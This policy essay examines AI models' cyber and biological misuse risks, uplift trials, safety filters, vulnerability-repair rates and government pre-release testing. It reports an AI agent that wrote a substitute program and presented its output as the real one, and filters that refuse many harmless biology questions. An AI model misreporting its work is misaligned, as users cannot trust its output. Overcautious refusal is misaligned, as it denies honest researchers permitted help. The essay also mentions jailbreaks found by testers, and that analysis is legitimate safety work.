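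Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called Anthropic's Mythos a "separate national security moment" while the Pentagon still had the company on its blacklist, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Mythos AI Has Raised Serious Cyber Security Concerns*. He had no reason to flatter Anthropic. The administration had banned federal use of the company's products, Anthropic was suing over the ban, and Michael had publicly called its chief executive a liar. Michael also argued that the government had a "cyber" problem rather than a "Mythos" problem. In May he predicted that OpenAI, xAI and Google would all have comparable models within about a year, as Breaking Defense's *Top Pentagon tech officials optimistic Mythos-style AI tools will improve cyber defense* (2026) reported. His colleague Katherine Sutton expected something better than Mythos within six months.

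Others made similar forecasts. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was not the only lab producing such models or considering a restricted release. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models at this level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that a lead of roughly six months does little to reduce the underlying risk. He was especially concerned about open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

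This view made the issue easier for the administration to act on, because a danger that every leading lab would soon share required a general policy, while one specific to Anthropic could have remained part of the administration's quarrel with the company. In early May the administration called in the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX to discuss Mythos Preview. It proposed mandatory vetting before release, modelled on the approval of medicines, according to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. The June order set up a voluntary scheme instead. The House Republican Policy Committee said its purpose was to give the government an "early look" at certain powerful models.

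Later tests bore out the forecasts. On 1 December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their networks, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest simulation UK AISI had built. The testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. This answers one objection to the spring's results, which was that several of those tests had supplied the flaw.

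### What happened outside the tests

By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026), over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and estimated that attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, close to the earlier share (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). For flaws discovered by AI, the share was about 1% in July. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was so far helping vulnerability researchers more than attackers (Poireault, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, 2026).

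The higher count of recorded vulnerabilities partly reflects better defence, because these flaws already existed and somebody has now found and reported them, usually so that the developer can fix them. But the total doubled while the percentage exploited held steady, so attackers exploited about twice as many flaws. That percentage may also rise later, since attackers have had little time to use flaws that became public in the autumn, and victims do not notice every attack.

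Google's security researchers counted more narrowly and found a smaller increase. Their report, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, 2026). Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about two-thirds higher. The researchers attributed the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly turning known flaws into exploits, rather than to a surge in newly discovered flaws. They thought attackers might be using AI to study patches for this purpose.

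In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Officials had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws vendors were uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On 24 November the agency announced it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*).

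The NCSC's November warning attributed the rise in attacks largely to freely available hacking software, originally written to test defences, rather than to the newest models. Attackers were combining this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). One such program was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave a typical attacker no ability that was previously out of reach. Some of the resold access may have been to leading closed models, so the distinction between frontier and cheap AI is unclear here.

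The public evidence therefore links frontier models such as Mythos Preview mostly to the surge in finding and repairing flaws, and the autumn's attacks to cheaper models and old weaknesses. It does not rule out that frontier models played a part in attacks, because attackers do not report which model they used and investigators may never find out.

### How much this supports early access

Reviewing closed models before release would have done little to stop the attacks the NCSC described, because they relied on open models already in circulation and on weaknesses that organisations could have fixed with older tools. The autumn's attacks therefore do not show that governments need to see frontier models first.

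A better argument rests on timing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploitation, and Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models catch up within about a year. Officials who examine a leading model before release can learn what criminals may be able to do cheaply a year later. Defenders with access to the model in the meantime can look for the same flaws before attackers have an equivalent tool. This reasoning applies to any lab whose model reaches the same level, so a threshold based on measured capability makes more sense than one aimed at one company.

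The evidence is much weaker on how long a government should hold a model back, or whether it should be able to. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely with no visible catastrophe, although it had solved the same simulated network as Mythos Preview. Sceptics take this as a sign that the fears were exaggerated. Wiblin offered other explanations: the safeguards may have worked, attackers may have been slow to adopt the model or good at hiding, or Mythos Preview may have been more dangerous. It is not possible to tell from the public record which explanation is right. Meanwhile, restricting a model definitely puts defenders outside the chosen group at a disadvantage, because they have to manage without it.

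Even defenders inside the group benefit from a head start only if they can repair the flaws they find, and in April the repairs had barely begun.

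## Why help with biology raises a different misuse concern

A company that learns of a flaw in its software can send a patch to every customer, but even a fast vaccine takes months to develop, test and manufacture, and people fall ill in the meantime. Because of this delay, and because a pandemic could do so much harm, AI labs take biological misuse seriously even though there is weaker evidence that their models help with it than with hacking.

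### One skill, two uses

Much of a biologist's work is analysis. Biologists work out which of many possible causes made an experiment fail. They interpret genetic sequences and judge what a change in them would do, and they design proteins that will attach to a chosen target in the body. Drug developers need all of these skills, and a person trying to make a weapon might too, because experiments fail for the same reasons whatever their purpose.

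The labs promote these skills as benefits. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that changes proposed by GPT-5 made a common procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. In August 2026, proteins designed by Claude attached to 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026).

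OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* followed in November 2026. It describes general-purpose models designing proteins by reasoning and writing code, work that scientists usually give to specialised software. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives results from two experiments. In the first, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each of five targets. GPT-6.2 had help from specialised models, which filled in the proteins' exact sequences and chose which designs to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool, reported a 19% success rate, but in a separate experiment, so the comparison is rough. In the second experiment, GPT-6.2 redesigned the binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions worked.

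Getting a design to attach to its target is an early step towards a medicine, and most designs that attach never become one. But the method is general, and the model's skill at it does not depend on whether the result would help or harm a patient. As with software, a request for help may give no indication of its purpose.

### A simple model of the risk

The expected harm from misuse is the number of people who try, times each person's chance of success, times the harm from one success. The figures below are invented to illustrate this calculation. In both columns, a model makes each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed.

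| Invented figures | Software attacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People who try each year | 100,000 | 10 |
| Chance that each succeeds, without the model | 5% | 0.01% |
| Harm from one success | $50,000 | $1 trillion |
| Expected harm per year, without the model | $250 million | $1 billion |
| Expected harm per year, with the model | $350 million | $1.4 billion |

The same modest help adds $100 million a year in expected damage in the software column and $400 million in the biological one, even though almost everyone who attempts a biological attack still fails. Police and insurers would probably notice if successful software attacks rose from 5,000 a year to 7,000, but no one would notice the biological increase, from one success every 1,000 years to one every 700 or so.

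The example also shows why researchers usually express uplift in biology as a ratio. The model raised the chance of success by 0.004 percentage points, which sounds negligible.

Nobody knows the real inputs well. If the chance of success without a model were 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected biological harm would be $1 million a year, far below the software figure. An uplift study can estimate the factor of 1.4 but none of the other numbers. A model might also change those other numbers by encouraging more people to try or by helping experts design something worse than what already exists. Most published studies have tested only whether novices become more likely to succeed.

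That chance is itself the product of several others, because a biological attack requires several difficult steps to succeed in turn. Suppose there are five, and a novice has a 20% chance at each. The chance of completing all five is about 1 in 3,100. If a model makes success at each step 1.4 times as likely, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 580, more than five times as high. But if the novice cannot do one of the steps, the overall chance is zero however much the model helps with the rest. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, but in reality someone who completes the first is probably more capable than average and more likely to complete the next.

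OpenAI applied the same reasoning to defence in its system card for GPT-5.6. It argued that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so a lab can place barriers along the whole chain, and an attacker who gets past one may still fail at another.

### Why software is a poor guide

Anyone who has a working exploit can copy the file and run it within seconds, but an idea in biology requires laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says "Progress runs through the lab" and contrasts this with mathematics and physics, where people can often check an idea without a physical experiment. In OpenAI's own protein work, somebody had to test 322 designs to learn that 287 showed no binding.

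Would-be attackers therefore need equipment, materials and practical skill as well as information, which gives society more chances to stop them than it has with software. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders. But this advantage may shrink. In the same article, OpenAI described connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. The system proposed experiments, ran them and learned from the results, and it cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Few people have access to such a facility today, and most of those who do are not the novices that AI labs worry about.

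Attempted biological attacks are also too rare to reveal trends, whereas security firms can count the software flaws attackers exploit each month and compare the figure with last year's. AI labs learned from real misuse when chatbots insulted people, but if they waited to do the same with biology, the first case might be a catastrophe. The evidence therefore has to come from exams, planning exercises and experiments with harmless substitutes, each of which measures something slightly different from whether a model would help someone carry out a real attack.

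### An exam that models passed early

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, published with others in April 2025. It covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Of its 279 questions, 172 require interpreting an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. A random guess would be correct about once in 16 attempts on the shortest lists and about once in 1,000 on the longest.

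*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on which expert virologists averaged 22.1%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and help from colleagues. The best model at the time outscored 94% of them, even on questions matched to each expert's speciality.

The test soon became much less useful as a warning. Anthropic had planned to treat the experts' average score as a warning threshold, but by May 2025 even its older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was above it. In any case, an expert who scores low on the test can still run a laboratory, and a model's high score does not show that a novice using it could do so.

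### The precautionary decisions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. To test whether Opus 4 could do this, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

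The internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. A group using the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Every participant made critical mistakes.

Anthropic's analysis treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and one of 5 times or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range. But both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points, and with so few participants, a second trial could easily have produced an uplift above 2.8. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

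The trial also could not have shown an uplift of 5, the upper threshold, whatever the model could do. The internet group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone using Opus 4 would have scored only four times as high. Planning exercises with a fairly competent control group always have a ceiling of this kind.

The other tests were inconclusive. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27 and one fewer than the previous model, but it did much better than that model on longer virology tasks. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as a way to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. They included real-time conversation filters, later monitoring, access controls, and rewards for reporting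 jailbreaks.

Anthropic was frank about what it did not know. It was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theory, and it relied on a probabilistic model to translate scores on paper plans into real-world risk. In June Ho and Berg (2025), of Epoch AI, put the doubt into the title of an article, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*

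OpenAI made a similar decision in July, when it launched ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run code on its own. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rated it "High" for biological and chemical risk, a category for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could push a model over it without any single one looking important.

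The agent's test results were good but not alarming. When OpenAI asked it how to fix errors in written laboratory procedures, it did better than any earlier OpenAI model in the comparison but scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions about tacit knowledge, which people learn from colleagues or by trying things themselves, it scored above the 80th percentile of experts (63%) but below the experts' consensus score (80%).

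Seven specialists then spent three to five hours each with a version that had no refusal training. They thought it would help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, because these people already had laboratory experience and could judge its answers. An undergraduate would still need practical skill. Some of the agent's mistakes could have set back even a person with some experience by months. SecureBio also saw the agent fail to install a design program, write its own substitute and present the output as the real program's. An expert might notice this, but a novice probably would not.

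Each company applied the safeguards because it could no longer show that its model was safe without them, though neither had shown that its model was dangerous. This seems reasonable to me given how lopsided the possible losses are, but it means that the 2025 decisions are weak evidence of how much the models could help an attacker.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) was the first large public study of people doing hands-on laboratory work with AI. Earlier studies had at most ten participants. In the summer of 2025, the researchers brought 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic,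 Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

The participants attempted five tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. Nobody taught them how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people who had models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who didn't (6.6%).

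This result does not prove that models do not help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but the actual rates were so low that one or two more successes could have reversed which group did better. They calculated that a trial with this few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures favoured the models. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model users succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and model users reached 21 of those stages at a higher rate than the others did. Pooling the evidence after the trial, the researchers estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data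 are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is another reason to treat the estimate as rough.

### Novices at a computer

The study by Zhang and colleagues, also from February 2026, points to a much larger effect. Its 57 novices answered difficult biology questions and solved design problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The study was only partly randomised. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with models and without them. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each worked either with models or without them throughout.

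Access to the models raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. The novices with models did better than expert virologists had.

Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, which is a little misleading because the interval they give for this figure is for an odds ratio. An odds ratio compares successes with failures, and is always further from 1 than the ratio of the success rates. Going from 5% to 17% multiplies accuracy by about 3.4, which is still a large uplift.

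In one virology design task, people who used the models did no better than people who didn't, scoring 53.4% compared with 58.2%. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that explained the method, and they suspect the models would otherwise have helped mainly by finding it. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result should be treated with some caution.

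They also report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because participants who mentioned no problem may not have tested the safeguards. Questions like those in the VCT, which omit explicitly hazardous material, contained little that would trigger a filter.

### Why exams and laboratories disagree

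An expert who writes a test question has already noticed what matters, described it in the right technical terms and made sure that an answer exists. A novice whose cultured cells are dying has to notice the problem, decide what might be relevant, put it into words and then judge the reply. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave wrong answers during the DNA assembly task. People with models ordered their materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

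Some of what the novices needed to learn was hard to convey in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video shows what careful handling looks like. Models can interpret photographs, yet 40% of the people with access to the models never uploaded an image. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, model users came to find the models less helpful, while people in the other group became more convinced that models would have helped.

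Zhang and colleagues saw something similar on computer-based tasks, where models working alone often outscored novices who were using them. The novices were evidently not using all of the models' ability. This gap could narrow as people get used to the technology, even if the models do not improve.

Scoring also explains some of the disagreement. An exam averages over many questions, so each additional correct answer raises the score. The laboratory trial's main measure gave credit only to people who completed all three core tasks, so anyone who stayed stuck at one point got no credit for earlier progress.

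The laboratory trial is the better guide to what a novice can do, but it has biases in both directions. Participants had a working laboratory, a stock of materials and separate tasks that they did not have to combine into one project, which made success easier than it would be for someone acting alone. But they stopped after eight weeks, and they used models from mid-2025 that are now several generations old.

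### The models of 2026

Anthropic reported two biology uplift trials in its April system card for Mythos Preview. In the virology trial, scores ranged from 0.27 for people without a model to 0.68 for those with Mythos Preview, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The uplift was about 2.5 times, as it was for Opus 4 a year before, but that trial set different tasks, and with a control score of 0.27 the ratio could not have exceeded 3.7. The fall in critical mistakes is probably more informative, because a single one can ruin an attempt.

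By June, Anthropic's main question had shifted from novices to whether Claude Mythos 5 could help create new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treated the model as able to help people make known ones, but judged that it was below the threshold for new ones, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups.

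In the simple model of risk, this differs from helping novices because there are far fewer such groups, but each is more likely to succeed and might do more harm. It is also harder to test, because there are few experts to compare a model with and because a realistic test could produce dangerous knowledge. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, found no automated test of this ability newer than one from May 2026.

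OpenAI's November tests of GPT-6.2 were more reassuring about this ability. According to findings quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), two leading experts in pandemic science gave a version without safeguards short, open-ended prompts, as a person with no specialised knowledge might. They concluded that it struggled to combine known ideas into new threats. This result does not show what a skilled team could get from the model with better questions.

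Another test required GPT-6.2 to design an experiment on harmless organisms, carry it out in a simulated automated laboratory, and recover from mistakes. Such tests matter because a person using a model that could direct laboratory robots would need much less hands-on laboratory skill. But the simulation assumed an advanced and well-funded facility, and OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

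Models' exam scores have kept rising. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested with its biological content filters off, scored higher on three of four sets of knowledge questions than every model SecureBio had previously tested. These scores don't show how GPT-5.6 Sol would have changed the result of the laboratory trial.

### Filters that stop honest biologists

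When labs are unsure how dangerous a model is and the worst outcome is very bad, they have reason to set their filters to block too much. This blocks many honest users, because they far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in a million people who ask a model about biology has bad intentions, and that a filter wrongly blocks only 1% of the others. It will turn away about 10,000 honest people for every malicious one it could catch.

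When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it admitted that the model's safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes reacted to harmless requests. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions caused the system to switch to an older model. SecureBio's tests of two other models give the complaint some support. Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its test sets. One covers dangerous pathogens, where refusals are easy to defend, but the other covers everyday practical work in molecular biology.

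As with hacking, the labs loosen the restrictions for people they have vetted. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life sciences, only to organisations it considers eligible. It also reserves the most sensitive biological abilities of GPT-5.6 for trusted users. A pharmaceutical company will qualify more easily than a student or a two-person start-up.

Under the June 2026 order, cyber capabilities alone determine which models are covered. So far this may have made little difference, because biological and hacking skills have tended to improve together. Mythos 5, the model whose biological capabilities Anthropic found hardest to judge, was also better at hacking than any other model the company had tested. But a model that specialised in biology and was mediocre at hacking could fall outside the order, however much it might help someone make a weapon.

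## What a government can do before release that it cannot do afterwards

Once a model is on general release, a government can test it like any other customer, and it can ask the lab for documents at any time. The case for earlier access therefore depends on what becomes impossible or much harder after launch. Supporters give four main reasons: the lab knows more about its model than the state does, a lab cannot undo some releases, defenders can use a head start, and security agencies know things about threats that labs do not.

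### What the lab knows

By launch, a lab has tested its model without safeguards and watched its own staff use it, while officials have seen little or nothing. This gap matters most before launch, when what officials learn can still change what the lab does. If they learn three months after launch that a model writes working exploits, they can warn hospitals, but attackers will already have had three months to use it.

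The lab may not know either. This is a reason to have a second group of testers, and government testers have bypassed filters in ways the labs had missed. But pre-release testers also miss things. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model after another company found a jailbreak. *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), says that company alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations.

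Sexton supports mandatory vetting but considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small to assess models systematically and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. Without enough skilled testers, a government with early access mostly reads the lab's own results a few weeks sooner.

### Releases that a lab cannot take back

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, nobody can retrieve them, even if someone later discovers a dangerous skill. If officials instead ask the lab to wait three weeks and find nothing wrong, users lose only three weeks of access. Waiting can therefore make sense even when the release would probably be harmless, provided that the possible harm is large and somebody is using the time to learn about the model. If no tests are under way, users wait just as long and officials learn nothing.

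This argument is strongest for open-weight models, which the US review framework exempts. A lab can withdraw a hosted model, but that is more disruptive than delaying its release, because customers may have built products on it. Sexton complains of "whiplash and uncertainty" after the Fable 5 suspension, which the administration later lifted without explaining why. He proposes that decisions to block or release a model have time limits and be as reversible as possible.

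Delaying a release can also do permanent harm. A hospital could lose its records to an attacker in the second week of a delay through a flaw that the new model would have found in the first, and approving the model in the third week would not restore the records.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose a new model has found 1,000 flaws, defenders fix 20 a day, and attackers get access to the model at general release. One flaw open to attackers for one day counts as one "flaw-day" of exposure.

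If defenders and attackers get the model on the same day, defenders finish the repairs 50 days after release. The number of open flaws falls steadily from 1,000 to zero, averaging 500, so total exposure is 500 × 50 = 25,000 flaw-days. If defenders get the model 30 days early, they fix 600 flaws before release. The other 400 take 20 more days, with an average of 200 open, so total exposure is 200 × 20 = 4,000 flaw-days.

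By fixing 60% of the flaws before release, defenders cut the exposure by 84%, because fewer flaws remain and defenders finish repairing them sooner. In general, with N flaws, r repairs a day and a head start of h days, the exposure is (N − rh)² / 2r, as long as some flaws remain at release. As a fraction of the exposure with no head start, this is (1 − rh/N)². This fraction depends only on the share of flaws that defenders fix before attackers get the model.

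| Repairs per day | Head start | Flaws open when attackers get a model | Exposure in flaw-days | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 1,000 | 25,000 | – |
| 20 | 30 days | 400 | 4,000 | 84% |
| 20 | 30 days, but a rival open model arrives on day 10 | 800 | 16,000 | 36% |
| 2 | None | 1,000 | 250,000 | – |
| 2 | 30 days | 940 | 220,900 | 12% |

If a rival open-weight model with the same skills is released on day 10, attackers can use that instead, and the last 20 days of the head start bring no benefit. If defenders fix only 2 flaws a day, even the full 30 days helps little. Fixing 4 a day with no head start would help far more, halving the exposure to 125,000 flaw-days.

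The example assumes that defenders know about all 1,000 flaws on the first day, work at a constant speed, and close each flaw everywhere as soon as they write the fix. It also assumes that attackers know none of the flaws before release and learn nothing from the fixes. These assumptions mostly make the head start look better than it would be. But the example also ignores that defenders can repair the most dangerous flaws first, and that attackers would need some time after release to find and exploit the flaws that remain.

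### How fast people repair what models find

Mozilla made 423 security fixes to Firefox in April 2026, or about 14 a day, which is not far below the faster rate in the example. But Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code and can release an update themselves. Much of the software that Anthropic's models have examined belongs to open-source projects with far fewer people.

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software through Project Glasswing and related work. On 2 November, seven months after Glasswing began, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with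 Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number of fixes had risen by only 15 since early September, while the models had produced 11,813 new findings.

Anthropic (2026) gave a higher figure on its dashboard for the same date, stating that maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. The two totals for reported flaws are nearly the same, so the disagreement is over how many have been fixed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a flaw counts as patched if a fix appeared after the report, and the ledger shows a flaw's details only when its disclosure window closes. That may explain part of the difference, but Anthropic does not reconcile the numbers.

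The ledger's count is probably a poor guide to how fast flaws have been repaired recently. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic's dashboard then showed 421 patched flaws, so the dashboard total rose by 208 in about two months while the ledger's rose by 15. Even the dashboard's more favourable count averages only about three repairs a day since April. At that rate, a 30-day head start would be enough to repair about 90 of the 5,087 reported flaws and would reduce exposure by less than 4%.

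This comparison is rough because the reports arrived at different times and are spread over 680 projects. It also leaves out repairs that companies make to their own products. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), an analysis on the German site KIberblick, points out that flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch never enter the ledger. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has an interest in choosing favorable examples, but large companies with their own security teams plausibly gain the most from a head start.

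For open-source projects, much of the delay comes before anyone writes a fix. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributed the delay to a shortage of people to validate the findings. The company has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them, leaving the maintainers to validate them. Of 34 such reports that the curl project's lead maintainer examined, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

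Maintainers also rate fewer flaws as urgent than Claude does. Garrity found that, of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high-severity or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The security experts Anthropic hired agreed with Claude's ratings much more closely in April. Findings also lose value the longer they go unreported. For 18 of the flaws in the ledger, someone had released a patch before Anthropic sent its report.

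Models can write patches too, but not yet reliably enough to solve the problem. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated flaws under varying instructions (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. Six flaws is a small sample, and these were probably harder to fix than the average flaw in Anthropic's ledger.

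### The PHP flaws, and a secret that leaked

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how long the repair took. A developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody then knew how to exploit it. The security team considered several fixes, each with serious drawbacks, and could not agree on one. The foundation called the resulting delay "a structural failure". On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and a researcher at the security firm Calif, which had started its audit only 12 days earlier, independently reported that the flaw was exploitable. The fix took another 71 days, although the foundation's security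 staff made it their top priority and eventually worked on it around the clock.

Even this urgent repair took more than twice as long as the 30-day head start in the example. Early access to a strong model had also not been enough by itself. PHP's developers had scanned the code with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but the foundation says the reports from August onwards made the full danger clear.

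The developers planned to give the largest web hosts the fixes before publishing them, and to keep the flaws secret until then. On 20 October an anonymous post revealed that two critical flaws existed and gave their identification numbers. The post soon came down, but Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reported that the security company watchTowr had publicly confirmed the flaws were real. Screenshots of an attack tool were also circulating. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, recounts that PHP brought its release forward by a day. Another company with advance knowledge, Chainguard, had already shipped the fixes to its customers. Its chief executive cited reports of attacks, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, thought those reports too weak to justify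 shipping early.

Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Mass activity began soon after the fixes came out. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, still judged that the secrecy had largely worked, because the big hosts were ready and the wave of hacked websites many people expected did not come. He also thought it was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. Many smaller servers remained unpatched. In November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them caused by an incomplete October fix, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

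The PHP case shows that a head start can protect the organisations inside the group even if the secret leaks near the end. But a larger group has more people who could leak it, while a small group leaves most of the internet without the fix until it is public. The case did not test pre-release access to a model, because strong models were already on general release by August.

### What the agencies know about threats

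Intelligence agencies may know which criminal groups or foreign services are trying to do something that a new model would make easier. Suppose an agency has learned that a hostile service is inside a power company's network but has not yet taken control of the equipment. A model good at taking control of such equipment would worry the agency much more than the model's average test score suggests. The lab could not know about the intrusion, and the agency might be unable to tell the lab about it.

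An agency might also have some idea of how many people are trying to build a biological weapon, which labs cannot measure.

For this reason, Sexton argues that safety evaluations should involve the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security. He adds that private auditors, which some members of Congress want to use instead of a government tester, would find it harder to get classified information.

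This argument is plausible but hard for outsiders to assess, because the evidence for it is secret. It also partly supports an alternative to access, since an agency could tell cleared lab employees what to test for without ever using the model itself. The agency needs access when it cannot share even that. If officials then ask a lab to delay a launch for reasons they cannot explain, neither the lab nor the public can tell whether those reasons are good.

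### When the tester also wants to use the model

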